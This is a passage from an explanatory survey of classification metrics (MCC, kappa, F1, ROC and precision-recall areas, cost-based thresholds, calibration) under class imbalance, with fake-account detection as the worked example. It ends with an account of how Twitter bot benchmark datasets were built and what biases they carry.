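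Chicco and Jurman (2023), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) should replace the ROC AUC*, extended the claim to ROC AUC, a popular measure that summarises performance over all thresholds. *HoarePrompt* (2025), which presents a system for judging whether computer programs are correct, uses MCC as its main measure and cites Chicco and Jurman's work as the reason.

The guarantee holds, but it is strong only when MCC is close to 1. MCC is the geometric mean of J and its counterpart, markedness, which is precision plus negative predictive value minus one. So when MCC is positive, none of the four rates can be lower than its square. An MCC of 0.9 means that all four are at least 81%. B's MCC of 0.59 guarantees only 35%, and B misses 60% of fakes.

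The case against F1 is also weaker for rare categories than Chicco and Jurman's 2020 examples suggest. F1 misleads in two of their six invented confusion matrices, where the positive class makes up 91% and 50% of cases. In the two matrices where positives are rare, F1 is appropriately low.

When nearly all accounts are genuine and the detector flags few of them, MCC is almost the same as the geometric mean of precision and recall, which ignores true negatives. On the example platform, the geometric mean is 0.71 for A and 0.60 for B, and the MCC is 0.69 for A and 0.59 for B. Baygin and colleagues show the same effect with a classifier that has 90 true positives, 10 false negatives and 10 false positives. Its MCC is −0.10 with no true negatives, 0.890 with 1,000 and 0.899 with 10,000, while its F1 stays at 0.900. MCC's use of all four cells therefore helps prevent misleading scores mainly when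 the positive class is common in the test set, as in the bot collections made up mostly of bots.

### Objections to MCC

Zhu (2020), in *On the performance of Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) for imbalanced dataset*, found that MCC "deteriorates seriously" on imbalanced data and judged it unsuitable for such data, rejecting the common view that it works even when the classes differ greatly in size. Chicco and Jurman reached the opposite conclusion the same year.

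The formula above predicts this kind of fall. Whether the fall is a defect depends on what the score is for. Precision falls as fakes become rarer, so a measure meant to show how trustworthy a detector's flags are should fall too. Zhu's objection rules out using MCC to compare results from data sets with different proportions of fakes, as Chicco and colleagues accept, but it doesn't rule out using MCC to compare detectors on the same representative test set.

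All these results assume that the labels are correct, and label errors distort informedness (J) as well as MCC. In *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, Foody (2023) simulated a classifier with recall and specificity of 80% on 1,000 cases, 100 of them positive, and then made 10% of the labels in each class wrong. The true J is 0.60 and the true MCC is 0.41. If the label errors are unrelated to the classifier's errors, Foody's counts give a J of 0.29 and an MCC of 0.26. If the labels and the classifier are wrong about the same cases, the counts give a J of 0.83 and an MCC of 0.73. In a more extreme simulation, with 30% of labels wrong in this correlated way, a classifier no better than a coin toss had an apparent MCC of up to 0.65.

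Correlated errors are plausible for bots, because an account that imitates a person well may fool both the annotators and the detector. Even uncorrelated errors badly distort measured performance when the category is rare. If annotators wrongly labelled 1% of genuine accounts as fake, regardless of A's decisions, A's apparent recall would be 65% at 4% prevalence. It would be only 9% at 0.1%, because at that prevalence most accounts labelled fake would be genuine. A's apparent J would fall from 0.63 to 0.07, so J would no longer be independent of prevalence.

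More recent work is mostly cautious about these measures. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025), which examines how language models select studies for literature reviews, defends MCC as unbiased and reasonably robust to imbalance. But it points out that MCC ignores whether one kind of error is more serious than the other, and proposes a weighted version. The choice of weight would need as much justification as the choice of β in an F-measure.

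*An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* (2026) warns that MCC can become unstable under extreme imbalance because it depends on the threshold. For example, at 0.1% prevalence, a stricter threshold that cut B's false positive rate from 0.2% to 0.1% without lowering recall would raise its MCC from 0.26 to 0.34 but hardly change its balanced accuracy. The increase in MCC is reasonable because half the false positives would be gone, but this sensitivity makes small differences in the threshold look like large differences between detectors. *SoftMCC* (2026) proposes a version of MCC that uses predicted probabilities instead of flags, and cautions against presenting it as a universal replacement for existing measures.

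Kappa has received less attention in this dispute. Chicco and Jurman left it out of their 2020 comparison partly because it is very sensitive to the totals of the confusion matrix (how many cases are positive and how many the classifier flags), but MCC is sensitive to them too. Baygin and colleagues give two matrices of 100 cases, both with 85% accuracy. Kappa and MCC are both 0.70 in the matrix with nearly balanced totals, but 0.32 and 0.33 in the one with skewed totals.

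Opitz finds kappa slightly easier to interpret than MCC. At 50% prevalence kappa equals J, whereas MCC also depends on how many cases the classifier flags. This is why, at that prevalence, the table gives B an MCC of 0.50 but a J of 0.40. Opitz also objects that an extra error can sometimes raise kappa or MCC. That matters for classifiers with several categories. With two categories, an extra error can't raise MCC, and it can raise kappa only if the classifier is already worse than chance.

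### How researchers justify their choice

Opitz examined 42 papers describing shared tasks, which are competitions where teams build classifiers for the same data. Only 24% of the papers gave a formula for their measure, and about one in ten gave a sensible argument for choosing it. Nearly three-quarters gave no argument or a stock phrase such as "as is standard". Some of the others mentioned only that the data were imbalanced. One justified MCC as a "balanced measurement when the classes are of very different sizes", which is close to the view that Zhu disputes.

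"Balanced" can mean that a score stays the same when prevalence changes, that it gives both classes equal weight, or that it is high only when a classifier does well on both. Balanced accuracy has the first two properties but not the third, since it can reach 0.75 for a detector that misses half of all fakes. MCC changes with prevalence, so it lacks the first. Stating only that the data are imbalanced doesn't explain which of these properties the measure should have.

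The choice of measure can change which classifier ranks first. In a 2017 competition to classify tweets as positive, negative or neutral, the organisers ranked 37 systems by average recall over the three classes and named two joint winners. The fifth-placed system had the highest accuracy, and its recall was more even across the classes than either winner's. Opitz argues that no measure is best for every purpose. He advises researchers to report complementary measures, such as accuracy and balanced accuracy, and to give the recall for each class when there are only a few classes.

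### Different detectors with the same score

Even with the platform and prevalence fixed, detectors that behave very differently can have the same MCC. All three detectors in this table have an MCC of 0.693 on the example platform.

| | Fakes flagged (of 4,000) | Genuine accounts flagged (of 96,000) | Precision | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious detector | 1,964 | 0 | 100% | 0.75 |
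| Detector A | 3,200 | 1,920 | 62.5% | 0.89 |
| Sweeping detector | 4,000 | 3,973 | 50.2% | 0.98 |

The cautious detector flags no genuine users but misses more than half of the fakes, while the sweeping detector finds every fake but wrongly flags nearly 4,000 genuine users. The two would therefore suit very different uses.

Balanced accuracy gives these three detectors different scores, but it fails to separate some others. A detector with A's rates reversed, 98% recall and 80% specificity, would also score 0.89. Yet it would wrongly flag 19,200 genuine accounts, ten times as many as A, and its precision would be 17%.

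Chicco and colleagues acknowledge that no single measure can be as informative as the full matrix, because a classifier's results depend on prevalence, recall and specificity, and one number can't preserve all three. Adding more summary scores is a clumsy way to recover the lost information because, as *LLM4SCREENLIT* notes, they all come from the same four cells, which are not independent of one another. A reader can rebuild the whole matrix from recall, specificity and the number of cases in each class, and then calculate any measure in this section.

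## Thresholds, curves and the cost of each error

A confusion matrix describes a detector at one threshold. Detector A's operator chose a threshold that flags 3,200 fake accounts and 1,920 genuine ones, but could have chosen a stricter or looser one without changing the program. For simplicity, suppose A gives each account one of five scores. The table shows how many accounts receive each score, and the results if the operator flags every account with that score or higher.

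| Score | Fake accounts with this score | Genuine accounts with this score | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1,800 | 192 | 45% | 0.2% | 90.4% |
| 0.61 | 600 | 384 | 60% | 0.6% | 80.6% |
| 0.37 | 800 | 1,344 | 80% | 2% | 62.5% |
| 0.09 | 400 | 3,840 | 90% | 6% | 38.5% |
| 0.004 | 400 | 90,240 | 100% | 100% | 4% |

The third row is A's current setting. In the first row, A wrongly flags 192 genuine users, as many as Detector B does, but catches 1,800 fakes to B's 1,600. B's higher precision and accuracy therefore came from its cautious setting, and A would beat it on both with a higher threshold, which two confusion matrices alone could not show.

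### The ROC curve and the area under it

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false positive rate at every threshold. It starts at the bottom left, where the detector flags nobody, and ends at the top right, where it flags everybody. Detector A's curve rises steeply to 45% recall at a false positive rate of 0.2%, reaches 80% at 2%, and then flattens.

The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen fake account scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.94 for A and would be 1 for a perfect ranking. A detector that ranked accounts at random would flag the same share of fake accounts as of genuine ones at any threshold. Its recall would equal its false positive rate, so the curve would be a diagonal line with an area of 0.5.

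### The precision-recall curve and the area under it

A precision-recall curve uses the same thresholds but plots precision against recall. A's curve starts at about 90% precision and falls to 4% when A flags everybody. The usual way to calculate the area is to average the precisions, weighting each by the recall gained at that threshold:

0.45 × 0.904 + 0.15 × 0.806 + 0.20 × 0.625 + 0.10 × 0.385 + 0.10 × 0.04 = 0.70

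With a random ranking, the flagged accounts are a random sample of all accounts, so precision is about equal to prevalence at every threshold. The area under the precision-recall curve is therefore also about equal to prevalence, which is 0.04 on the example platform. On Pronbots-2019, where 92% of the accounts are bots, a random ranking would score about 0.92. *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* gives a similar warning about an image benchmark on which random predictions score 0.90.

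The next table keeps A's recall and false positive rate at each threshold and changes only the share of fakes.

| Prevalence | ROC area | Precision-recall area | Precision-recall area, random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.5 |
| 4% | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.04 |
| 1% | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.01 |
| 0.1% | 0.94 | 0.11 | 0.001 |

Researchers disagree about whether the constant second column is a strength or a defect.

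### The case for precision-recall curves

Davis and Goadrich (2006), in *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves*, wrote that ROC curves can give an "overly optimistic view" of an algorithm when the classes are very unequal. When negatives are plentiful, thousands of extra false positives barely raise the false positive rate but sharply lower precision. Davis and Goadrich compared two cancer-detection algorithms whose ROC curves looked similar and close to ideal. The precision-recall curves showed a clear advantage for one and much room for improvement in both.

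They prove that, on a fixed data set, each point on an ROC curve corresponds to a point on the precision-recall curve with the same confusion matrix, except where recall is zero. So if one detector's ROC curve is never below another's, its precision-recall curve is never below the other's either. The choice of curve can therefore affect how detectors rank only when their curves cross.

When they do cross, the two areas can disagree completely. Davis and Goadrich constructed an example with 20 positives and 2,000 negatives:

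| | ROC area | Precision-recall area |
|---|---|---|
| First ranking | 0.813 | 0.514 |
| Second ranking | 0.875 | 0.038 |

The first ranking puts more than half of the positives near the top but ranks the rest poorly. The second is better on average over the whole list but has few positives near the top. For a team that can review only 20 cases, the first is far more useful.

They also found that joining two points with a straight line, which is correct on a ROC curve, usually overstates the area under a precision-recall curve. In an extreme case with a single measured point, at 2% recall and 100% precision, straight lines gave an area of 0.50 when the correct value was 0.031.

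Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) used simulations to support the claim in their title, *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*. They drew scores for 1,000 positives and either 1,000 or 10,000 negatives. One simulated classifier found 500 positives in both datasets, with 160 false positives in the balanced data and 1,600 in the imbalanced data. Both results fall on the same point of the ROC curve, although precision drops from about 76% to 24%. They also simulated two classifiers that both had a ROC area of 0.8. The one that placed many more positives at the top of its ranking had a higher precision-recall area.

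They then retested five programs that search for microRNA genes, which produce short regulatory molecules. On a worm genome with 111 positives and 13,444 negatives, RNAmicro had the best ROC area, 0.886, but a precision-recall area of only 0.054. MiRFinder had a lower ROC area, 0.772, but a higher precision-recall area, 0.106. A random ranking would have had a precision-recall area of 0.008, so both programs were better than chance, but neither was reliable.

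These results show that a classifier with a respectable ROC area can have very low precision, and that the classifier with the largest ROC area may not have the largest precision-recall area. This doesn't mean that the ROC area is inflated. Saito and Rehmsmeier blame "an intuitive but wrong interpretation of specificity", which is a mistake in reading the plot.

### The case for ROC area

In *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) simulated three classifiers of different quality on 10,000 cases, with positives making up 1%, 10% or 50%, and repeated each simulation 1,000 times. Each classifier's typical ROC area stayed the same as the share of positives changed, while its precision-recall area changed drastically. They conclude that the ROC area measures the classifier, while the precision-recall area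 also reflects the data set.

Richardson and colleagues tried to remove the effect of prevalence from the precision-recall area by subtracting the area of a random ranking, dividing by it and rescaling, but none of these worked. For example, Detector A's area is about twice the random ranking's at 50% prevalence, 17 times at 4% and 106 times at 0.1%, so dividing gives very different results even though the detector's ability to rank accounts never changes.

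The ROC area is stable only if the added negatives resemble the existing ones. When Richardson and colleagues added many copies of the lowest-scoring negative to an antibody data set, the ROC area rose towards 1 and the precision-recall area did not change. Someone testing a bot detector could get the same effect by adding thousands of obviously human accounts.

For users who care mainly about the top of the ranking, they recommend a partial ROC area, which counts only thresholds with a false positive rate below a limit. This measure separated the two classifiers with equal full areas and still did not depend on prevalence. Their limit of 10% is far too loose for most moderation, since it would allow 9,600 wrongly flagged users on the example platform. It is also too loose for their own example of a scientist who can test 100 of 100,000 antibodies. Even if all 100 were false positives, the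 false positive rate would be only about 0.1%.

*A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves how the two areas differ. Suppose each fake account's score is used in turn as the threshold. The ROC area is one minus the average false positive rate at those thresholds. The precision-recall area is also one minus an average, but it first divides each false positive rate by the share of all accounts that score above the threshold, then multiplies the average by the share of accounts that are genuine. Few accounts score above a high threshold, so false positives there count for much more in the precision-recall area.

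They define a ranking mistake as a genuine account placed immediately above a fake one. Correcting a mistake raises the ROC area by the same amount anywhere in the list, but raises the precision-recall area more near the top. Suppose A ranked all 100,000 accounts without ties. Swapping a genuine account in first place with a fake in second would raise the precision at the fake's position from 50% to 100%. The same swap around place 5,120 would raise it from 62.50% to 62.51%, so the first correction adds about 4,000 times as much to the precision-recall area.

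McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice between the ROC area and the precision-recall area should depend on which mistakes matter, and that class imbalance alone is no reason to prefer the latter. They recommend the ROC area when nobody yet knows how a model will be used or when missed positives are especially serious. They recommend the precision-recall area when false positives are a serious problem and fairness between groups is not a concern.

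The fairness condition comes from another of their theorems. If positives are sufficiently rarer in one group than in another, and the scores for that group are accurate probabilities, the correction that most improves the precision-recall area will lie entirely within the other group. They tested this on artificial groups in which 5% and 1% of cases were positive. In one experiment, they shuffled scores slightly and kept the best of 15 versions at each step. Choosing by precision-recall area made the ranking worse for the 1% group, while choosing by ROC area improved it for both. On four real data sets, the effect was mild, and the results were mixed where the groups had similar prevalence. On a social network where fake accounts are more common in one language, choosing detectors by precision-recall area could favour improvements for that language.

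They also searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 claiming that the area under the precision-recall curve is better for imbalanced data. Of these, 167 cited nothing for the claim and another 135 cited only papers that don't make it. The most common wrong citation was Davis and Goadrich, who recommended the curves but not the area under them.

### Which area suits rare accounts?

Richardson and colleagues are right that imbalance doesn't inflate the ROC area, so it is the better choice for comparing detectors tested on data with different shares of bots. But it treats all ranking mistakes equally, which is hard to justify for a rare category. About 95% of A's ROC area comes from the part of the curve where A would flag more than 6% of genuine users. A platform would rarely use those thresholds, so a better ranking there would raise the ROC area without changing any decision. The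 precision-recall area is more relevant for choosing between detectors on one platform, provided that the test set has the same share of bots as the platform.

Recent papers give contradictory advice about the ROC area. *Identifying social bots via heterogeneous motifs based on Naïve Bayes model* calls it "particularly useful in imbalanced settings". *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026), a guide to choosing measures, warns that it can be deceptive under severe imbalance, and *VAE-Inf* (2026), which presents a method for classifying imbalanced data, calls it potentially misleading. The bot paper's view is defensible because the paper compares results across four benchmarks, but a high ROC area doesn't show what share of flagged accounts would be bots on a real platform.

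A study of network traffic shows how different the two numbers can look. In *Botnet Detection on CTU-13 Using Lightweight Machine Learning Models*, Gurappa, Iyengar and colleagues (2025) analysed about 10.6 million records of connections between computers. Of these, 2.48% came from botnets (networks of hijacked machines, not automated social-media accounts). They kept this natural proportion in both the training and test data.

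| | ROC area | Precision-recall area | Best F1 | Precision at best F1 | Recall at best F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.968 | 0.542 | 0.544 | 49.8% | 60.1% |
| Decision tree | 0.946 | 0.448 | 0.491 | 47.7% | 50.6% |
| Logistic regression | 0.700 | 0.084 | 0.105 | 6.0% | 41.1% |

Logistic regression, the simplest of the three models, had a ROC area of 0.70, which might seem mediocre, but its precision-recall area was 0.084, only about three times the 0.025 expected from random guessing. At the threshold with the best F1, about 16 of every 17 alarms were false. Even the random forest, with a ROC area near 0.97, raised as many false alarms as true ones at its best F1.

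An ROC area of 0.70 means that a random botnet record outscores a random harmless one 70% of the time, whether or not the data are balanced. That is not enough when there are 39 harmless records for every botnet record. Gurappa and colleagues say the ROC area can look optimistic because true negatives dominate, which is not quite the reason. Their study supports using precision-recall to judge whether a detector is usable, but it gives no example of the ROC area choosing the wrong model, because the ROC and precision-recall areas rank the three models in the same order.

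### When to flag an account

A curve shows which combinations of errors are available, but choosing one requires judging how bad each error is. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) states the general principle that the best decision is the one with the lowest expected cost, given the probability of each class.

To apply the principle, the operator needs calibrated scores, which means that among accounts with a score of 0.37, about 37% are fake. A's scores in the first table have this property. Suppose that an account has probability *p* of being fake and that correct decisions cost nothing. Flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × the cost of a false positive. Leaving it alone has an expected cost of *p* × the cost of a missed fake. Flagging is cheaper when

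*p* × cost of a miss > (1 − *p*) × cost of a false positive

which rearranges to

*p* > cost of a false positive / (cost of a false positive + cost of a miss)

If both errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If suspending a genuine user is nine times as bad as missing a fake, it is 0.9. If flagged users only have to confirm a phone number, and missing a fake is nine times as bad as inconveniencing a genuine user this way, it is 0.1. A platform can also combine the two responses, asking for a phone number at 0.1 and suspending at 0.9.

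The same reasoning gives the point at which A, at its current setting, becomes a better choice than B. A misses 1,600 fewer fakes than B but wrongly flags 1,728 more users, so it is cheaper when

1,600 × cost of a miss > 1,728 × cost of a false positive

or when a missed fake costs more than 1.08 times as much as a wrongly flagged user. Accuracy counts every error once, so it silently sets this ratio to 1, just below the point where the ranking changes. That is why B had the higher accuracy. Anyone who thinks that a miss is even 10% worse than a false alarm should prefer A.

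The next table gives a weighted total of each detector's errors, with each wrongly flagged user counting as 1. In the last column, A's operator can adjust the threshold.

| Cost of a missed fake | Best threshold | A, current setting | B | A, best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 2,000 | 432 | 400 (flag nobody) |
| 1 | 0.50 | 2,720 | 2,592 | 2,176 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 5,920 | 12,192 | 5,920 |
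| 20 | 0.05 | 17,920 | 48,192 | 13,760 |

With the best threshold, A's errors do less total harm than B's in every row. When a false positive is ten times as bad as a miss, even A's highest score is too weak to justify flagging an account, so flagging nobody does the least harm. When a miss is 20 times as bad as a false positive, A should still flag only 9.4% of accounts. Even then, most of the thresholds that contribute to its ROC area are irrelevant.

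The costs are hard to estimate. Losing an account is worse for a shop that sells through it than for someone who no longer uses it, and a fake account may sit idle or be used to defraud pensioners. But a rough range may be enough. With A's five scores, the current threshold is best for any cost ratio between about 1.7 and 9.6. A real detector has many more scores, so its best threshold would move more gradually as the ratio changes, but an operator could still check whether the decision changes much across a plausible range of costs.

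### Fixed error rates and review queues

Operators who don't want to weigh one kind of error against the other can limit the rate of one and measure the other. For example, a platform might decide to flag no more than 0.2% of genuine users. At that limit, A's recall is 45% and B's is 40%, so A is better. This comparison is easier to explain than the area under a curve, and it depends only on a threshold that the platform would use.

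The limit should depend on the number of people affected. A false positive rate of 0.2% means 192 wrongly flagged users on the example platform but 2 million on a service with a billion genuine accounts. If the limit is based on a tolerable number of complaints, it has to be stricter on the larger service.

A team of human reviewers can check only a certain number of accounts, so the natural measure is precision among the top *k* accounts, where *k* is the team's capacity. If reviewers check 1,000 of the accounts that A scores at 0.90, they will find about 900 fakes, which gives a precision of 90% and a recall of 23%. There are 4,000 fakes, so 1,000 checks can find at most 25% of them, and the low recall mostly reflects the size of the team.

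The same figures can help a manager decide whether to hire more reviewers. A's current setting produces 5,120 flags. If the team could check 10,000 accounts, the extra 4,880 checks would find only about 400 more fakes, or one for every 12 accounts. In the top group, nearly every check finds one. Whether the extra checks are worthwhile depends on how the cost of a missed fake compares with the cost of the reviewer time needed to find it.

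A fixed threshold and a fixed queue behave differently when the number of fake accounts changes. If an attacker registers 20,000 crude fakes overnight, a fixed threshold sends them all to the reviewers, who can't keep up. A fixed queue keeps the workload steady but leaves most of the attack unchecked. On a quiet day, the fixed queue fills with weaker cases, so precision falls even though the detector hasn't changed.

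*VAE-Inf* compares methods that come without thresholds by having each one flag as many cases as there are positives, a convention suggested by Hand and Christen. This is a fair way to compare rankings in an experiment, but an operator would need to know the true prevalence to use it, and a platform has no reason to flag exactly that many accounts.

### The threshold that maximises F1

Researchers often choose the threshold that gives the highest F1. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, prove that this threshold is half the highest F1 when scores are calibrated.

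The reason is clear when F1 is written as 2TP / (positive cases + flagged cases). Flagging one more account with probability *p* of being fake adds 2*p* to the numerator, on average, and 1 to the denominator. This raises F1 only if 2*p* is greater than the current F1, so *p* must be more than half of F1. A's best F1 is 0.70, which puts the cutoff at 0.35. A should therefore flag accounts scoring 0.37 but not those scoring 0.09, as it does at its current setting.

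With calibrated probabilities, the threshold that maximises F1 is half the highest achievable F1, so it never exceeds 0.5. Maximising F1 is therefore unsuitable when flagging a genuine user is worse than missing a fake, because minimising expected cost then requires a threshold above 0.5.

The F1 threshold also implies a cost ratio. Setting half of F1 equal to the threshold in the cost rule shows that a missed positive counts as (2 / F1) − 1 times as bad as a false alarm. This ratio is about 1.9 for A. In the network-traffic study, it is 2.7 for the random forest and 18 for logistic regression. Maximising F1 therefore gives far more weight to a missed botnet connection when the detector is worse, even though the miss does the same harm whichever detector makes it.

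Lipton and colleagues encountered an extreme case with a system that assigns medical papers subject headings from a list of 26,853, many of them rare. If the system has no useful information about a rare heading, maximising the average F1 across headings makes it assign that heading very often.

Decisions also depend on which other cases are in the batch. Lipton and colleagues give the example of a case with a probability of 0.1. The classifier flags it if it has the highest probability in its batch, but not if many others have a probability of 0.5, because the threshold is then about one third. A platform could therefore flag an account one day and not the next on the same evidence. Under the cost rule, the threshold changes only if the costs of the errors change.

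### Choosing a threshold without using the test data

If researchers try many thresholds on the test set and report the best result, part of that result is luck. The usual remedy is to divide the labelled data into three parts. Researchers train the model on the first, choose the threshold on the second (the validation set), and measure performance on the third (the test set).

Gurappa and colleagues chose their F1 thresholds on the test set, and they note that anyone deploying a detector should use a validation set instead. Luck probably made little difference with about 3 million test records, but it could matter a lot in a test with a few dozen bots. The results are still informative when compared with those at the default threshold of 0.5, where logistic regression found only 0.3% of the botnet records. The random forest found 36% at that threshold and 60% at its best threshold of 0.217.

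Qian, Zhao and Niu (2026) follow the stricter procedure in *CSC*, a bot detector that combines separate scores for an account's text, profile, behaviour and connections. They use only validation data to calibrate the scores, weight them and choose the threshold. They calibrate the scores with Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve that converts each raw score into a probability.

On TwiBot-22, a collection of Twitter accounts, calibration cut the expected calibration error, the average gap between the scores and the actual share of bots, from 0.26 to 0.09. The best threshold dropped from 0.70 to 0.20, while F1 rose only from 0.591 to 0.595 and the ROC area stayed at 0.781. Calibration hardly improved the detector's ability to tell bots from humans, but it made the scores much closer to real probabilities. The uncalibrated detector's threshold of 0.70 would have been far too high for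 the calibrated one.

The scores were still not perfectly calibrated. If they had been, the best F1 threshold would have been about 0.30, not 0.20, by the rule of Lipton and colleagues. An operator applying the cost rule would need to check calibration near the intended threshold, because a small average calibration error can hide a larger one there.

### How resampling distorts the scores

Balancing the training data is a common cause of poor calibration. Researchers often discard negatives or duplicate positives so that the model doesn't learn to ignore the rare class. The model then learns from data in which half the accounts are fake, so its scores are too high for the real platform. Balancing the data before setting aside the test set also contaminates the test.

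If the model fits its training data well, the size of the distortion can be calculated. An account with probability *p* of being fake has odds of *p* / (1 − *p*). The example platform has 24 genuine accounts for each fake one, and the balanced training set has one genuine account for each fake one, so balancing multiplies the odds by 24. A score of 0.5 from the balanced model therefore corresponds to a real probability of 4%, and a score of 0.90 to only 27%.

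If A's developers had trained it this way, its five scores would be about 0.996, 0.97, 0.93, 0.71 and 0.10. An operator who left the threshold at 0.5 would flag all 9,360 accounts in the first four groups, and 62% of those accounts are genuine. To treat the two errors as equally bad, the operator would need a threshold of 0.96.

This may partly explain why BERT lost precision but gained recall when Nguyen and colleagues balanced their training data on threatening texts. Lowering the threshold on the original model would have had a similar effect. Without the full curves, we can't tell how much the retraining improved the model's ranking and how much it only shifted the scores.

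Resampling is sometimes appropriate. Elkan's theorem shows how to change the proportion of negatives in the training data so that the model makes the best decisions given the relative harm of the two errors. On the example platform, equal classes and a threshold of 0.5 are right if a missed fake is 24 times as bad as a wrongly flagged user. Researchers who balance their data out of habit assume that ratio unintentionally.

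Dividing the odds by 24 can correct the scores, as can recalibrating on validation data with the platform's natural mix. Scores need the same kind of correction whenever prevalence changes, since a score calibrated when 4% of accounts were fake will be too high when only 1% are. The ROC and precision-recall areas can't reveal either problem, because multiplying all the odds by the same number leaves the ranking of accounts unchanged.

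## Test sets whose mix differs from the platform

Researchers also balance test sets, which distorts the published results as well as the scores. *Improving Fake Profile Detection Through Multimodal Learning and Research-Guided Feature Integration* (2026), for example, uses the Twitter collection TwiBot-22, in which 86% of accounts are human. To offset this imbalance, the researchers drew equal numbers of humans and bots, 30,000 accounts in all, and took their training, validation and test data from those. They also kept only accounts with complete profile data and a retrievable picture, which may have removed the fakes made with the least effort. Their test set therefore differs from TwiBot-22 in the kinds of account it contains as well as in the ratio of humans to bots.

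### How researchers assemble the collections

Random sampling is an inefficient way to find bots, since at 4% prevalence a sample of 1,000 accounts contains only about 40. Researchers therefore look where bots are common and often take their human accounts from somewhere else. Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023) describe the origins of 28 sets of Twitter accounts in *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*. Some teams bought fake followers from online sellers. Others ran honeypots, which are decoy accounts that attract spammers, or searched for accounts that had posted links from public blacklists. The humans include celebrities, users who answered a question, and people who followed a research project's account and passed a CAPTCHA. The share of bots in such a collection depends on how many accounts of each kind the team gathered, so it doesn't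 indicate the share on the platform.

In *TwiBot-20*, Feng, Wan and colleagues (2021) tried to cover a wider range of accounts. They started from 40 accounts in politics, business, entertainment and sport, then followed links to friends and followers for up to three steps. They counted every verified account as human. For the others, they accepted a label if four of five paid annotators agreed. They settled the remaining cases by messaging the users or examining the accounts themselves, and discarded those they still disagreed about.

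Feng, Tan and colleagues (2022) built *TwiBot-22*, a larger successor with a million accounts, starting from the account of a machine-learning conference. At each step they deliberately picked accounts with unusual profiles, such as very many or very few followers, as well as ordinary ones. Experts labelled 1,000 accounts, and software trained partly on their decisions labelled the rest.

The table gives the make-up of six collections. The counts for Yang-2013 come from Hays and colleagues and the others from the TwiBot-22 paper.

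| Collection | Where the accounts came from | Bots | Humans | Bot share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midterm-2018 | users of hashtags about the 2018 US elections | 42,446 | 8,092 | 84.0% |
| Cresci-2017 | spam campaigns and bought followers; humans who answered a question | 10,894 | 3,474 | 75.8% |
| Cresci-2015 | bought followers; volunteers and Italian users | 3,351 | 1,950 | 63.2% |
| TwiBot-20 | links from 40 starting accounts | 6,589 | 5,237 | 55.7% |
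| TwiBot-22 | links from one starting account | 139,943 | 860,057 | 14.0% |
| Yang-2013 | posters of malicious links; others from the same search | 1,000 | 10,000 | 9.1% |

Bots are the majority in four of the six collections. The accounts in TwiBot-22 are not a random sample, so even its 14% bot share is not an estimate of how common bots were on Twitter. Counts also differ between versions of a collection. The TwiBot-20 paper lists 7,049 bots and 2,764 humans for Cresci-2017, a bot share of 72%.

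The accounts in a test set can also be easier or harder to classify than those on the platform. Discarding disputed accounts makes a test easier. Suspensions may make it harder, because researchers who download an old collection again get only the bots that Twitter missed. When Echeverría, De Cristofaro and colleagues (2018) downloaded old collections again for *LOBO*, one group of spammers had shrunk to a single account.

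Taking bots and humans from different sources creates another problem, because a detector can learn to recognise the source instead of the bot. *FISSION* (2026), which presents a method for enlarging bot training data, notes that the sources in Cresci-2015 are closely associated with whether an account is a bot or a human. It therefore treats its results on Cresci-2015 only as a comparison within that dataset.

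### Simple rules that nearly match the best detectors

Hays and colleagues tested how much a detector could gain from such shortcuts. They trained small decision trees on 11 collections. Each tree classified an account through a series of at most four yes/no checks, using only the types of information available to the best published detector for that collection. The table compares some of the results with the trivial baseline.

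| Collection | Questions in a row | Trivial baseline | Tree's accuracy | Best published accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cresci-2017 | 1 | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| Midterm-2018 | 1 | 84% | 97% | 98% |
| TwiBot-20 | 1 | 56% | 82% | 87% |
| Caverlee-2011 | 2 | 54% | 91% | 99% |
| Yang-2013 | 4 | 91% | 96% | 99% |
| RTbust-2019 | 4 | 51% | 71% | 93% |

The tree's accuracy was within five percentage points of the published figure on seven of the ten collections that had one. The gap in F1 was sometimes wider. On Yang-2013, where bots are rare, the tree missed many of the bots, so its F1 was 0.71, compared with 0.90 for the best detector.

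Such simple rules can work because they pick up on how a dataset was collected. One successful tree for Cresci-2017 checks only whether an account has tweeted the word "earthquake". The dataset's humans came from an earlier project on natural disasters, in which an automated account replied to people who had tweeted about earthquakes to ask what was happening. The tree recognises the people from that project and can't be expected to find humans elsewhere.

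For TwiBot-20, the rule labels an account human if Twitter had verified it and a bot otherwise. It catches every bot in the collection because the team had counted all verified accounts as human. Its balanced accuracy of 0.80 therefore implies that it wrongly flags about 40% of the humans. In Caverlee-2011, an account's creation date is an important clue because few of the spam accounts were more than a month old when the researchers began collecting them.

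RTbust-2019 is the clearest exception. The best detector on this dataset used the time between an account's retweets, data that Hays and colleagues did not have. But the dataset's creators had also used suspicious retweeting patterns to identify the bots, so a simple rule that used those times might have done much better.

### Detectors that fail on other collections

If simple rules succeed because bots are easy to recognise, a detector trained on one collection should also work on the others. Hays and colleagues tested this with random forests, which combine many decision trees, using the numbers of followers, accounts followed, tweets and lists. Most forests trained on one collection and tested on another did no better than guessing, and some did worse, which can happen when the bots are very active in one collection and the humans are very active in the other.

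They also trained forests on all but one of the collections. The table shows balanced accuracy on unseen accounts from the training collections and on the collection left out.

| Collection left out | Same collections as training | Collection left out |
|---|---|---|
| TwiBot-20 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
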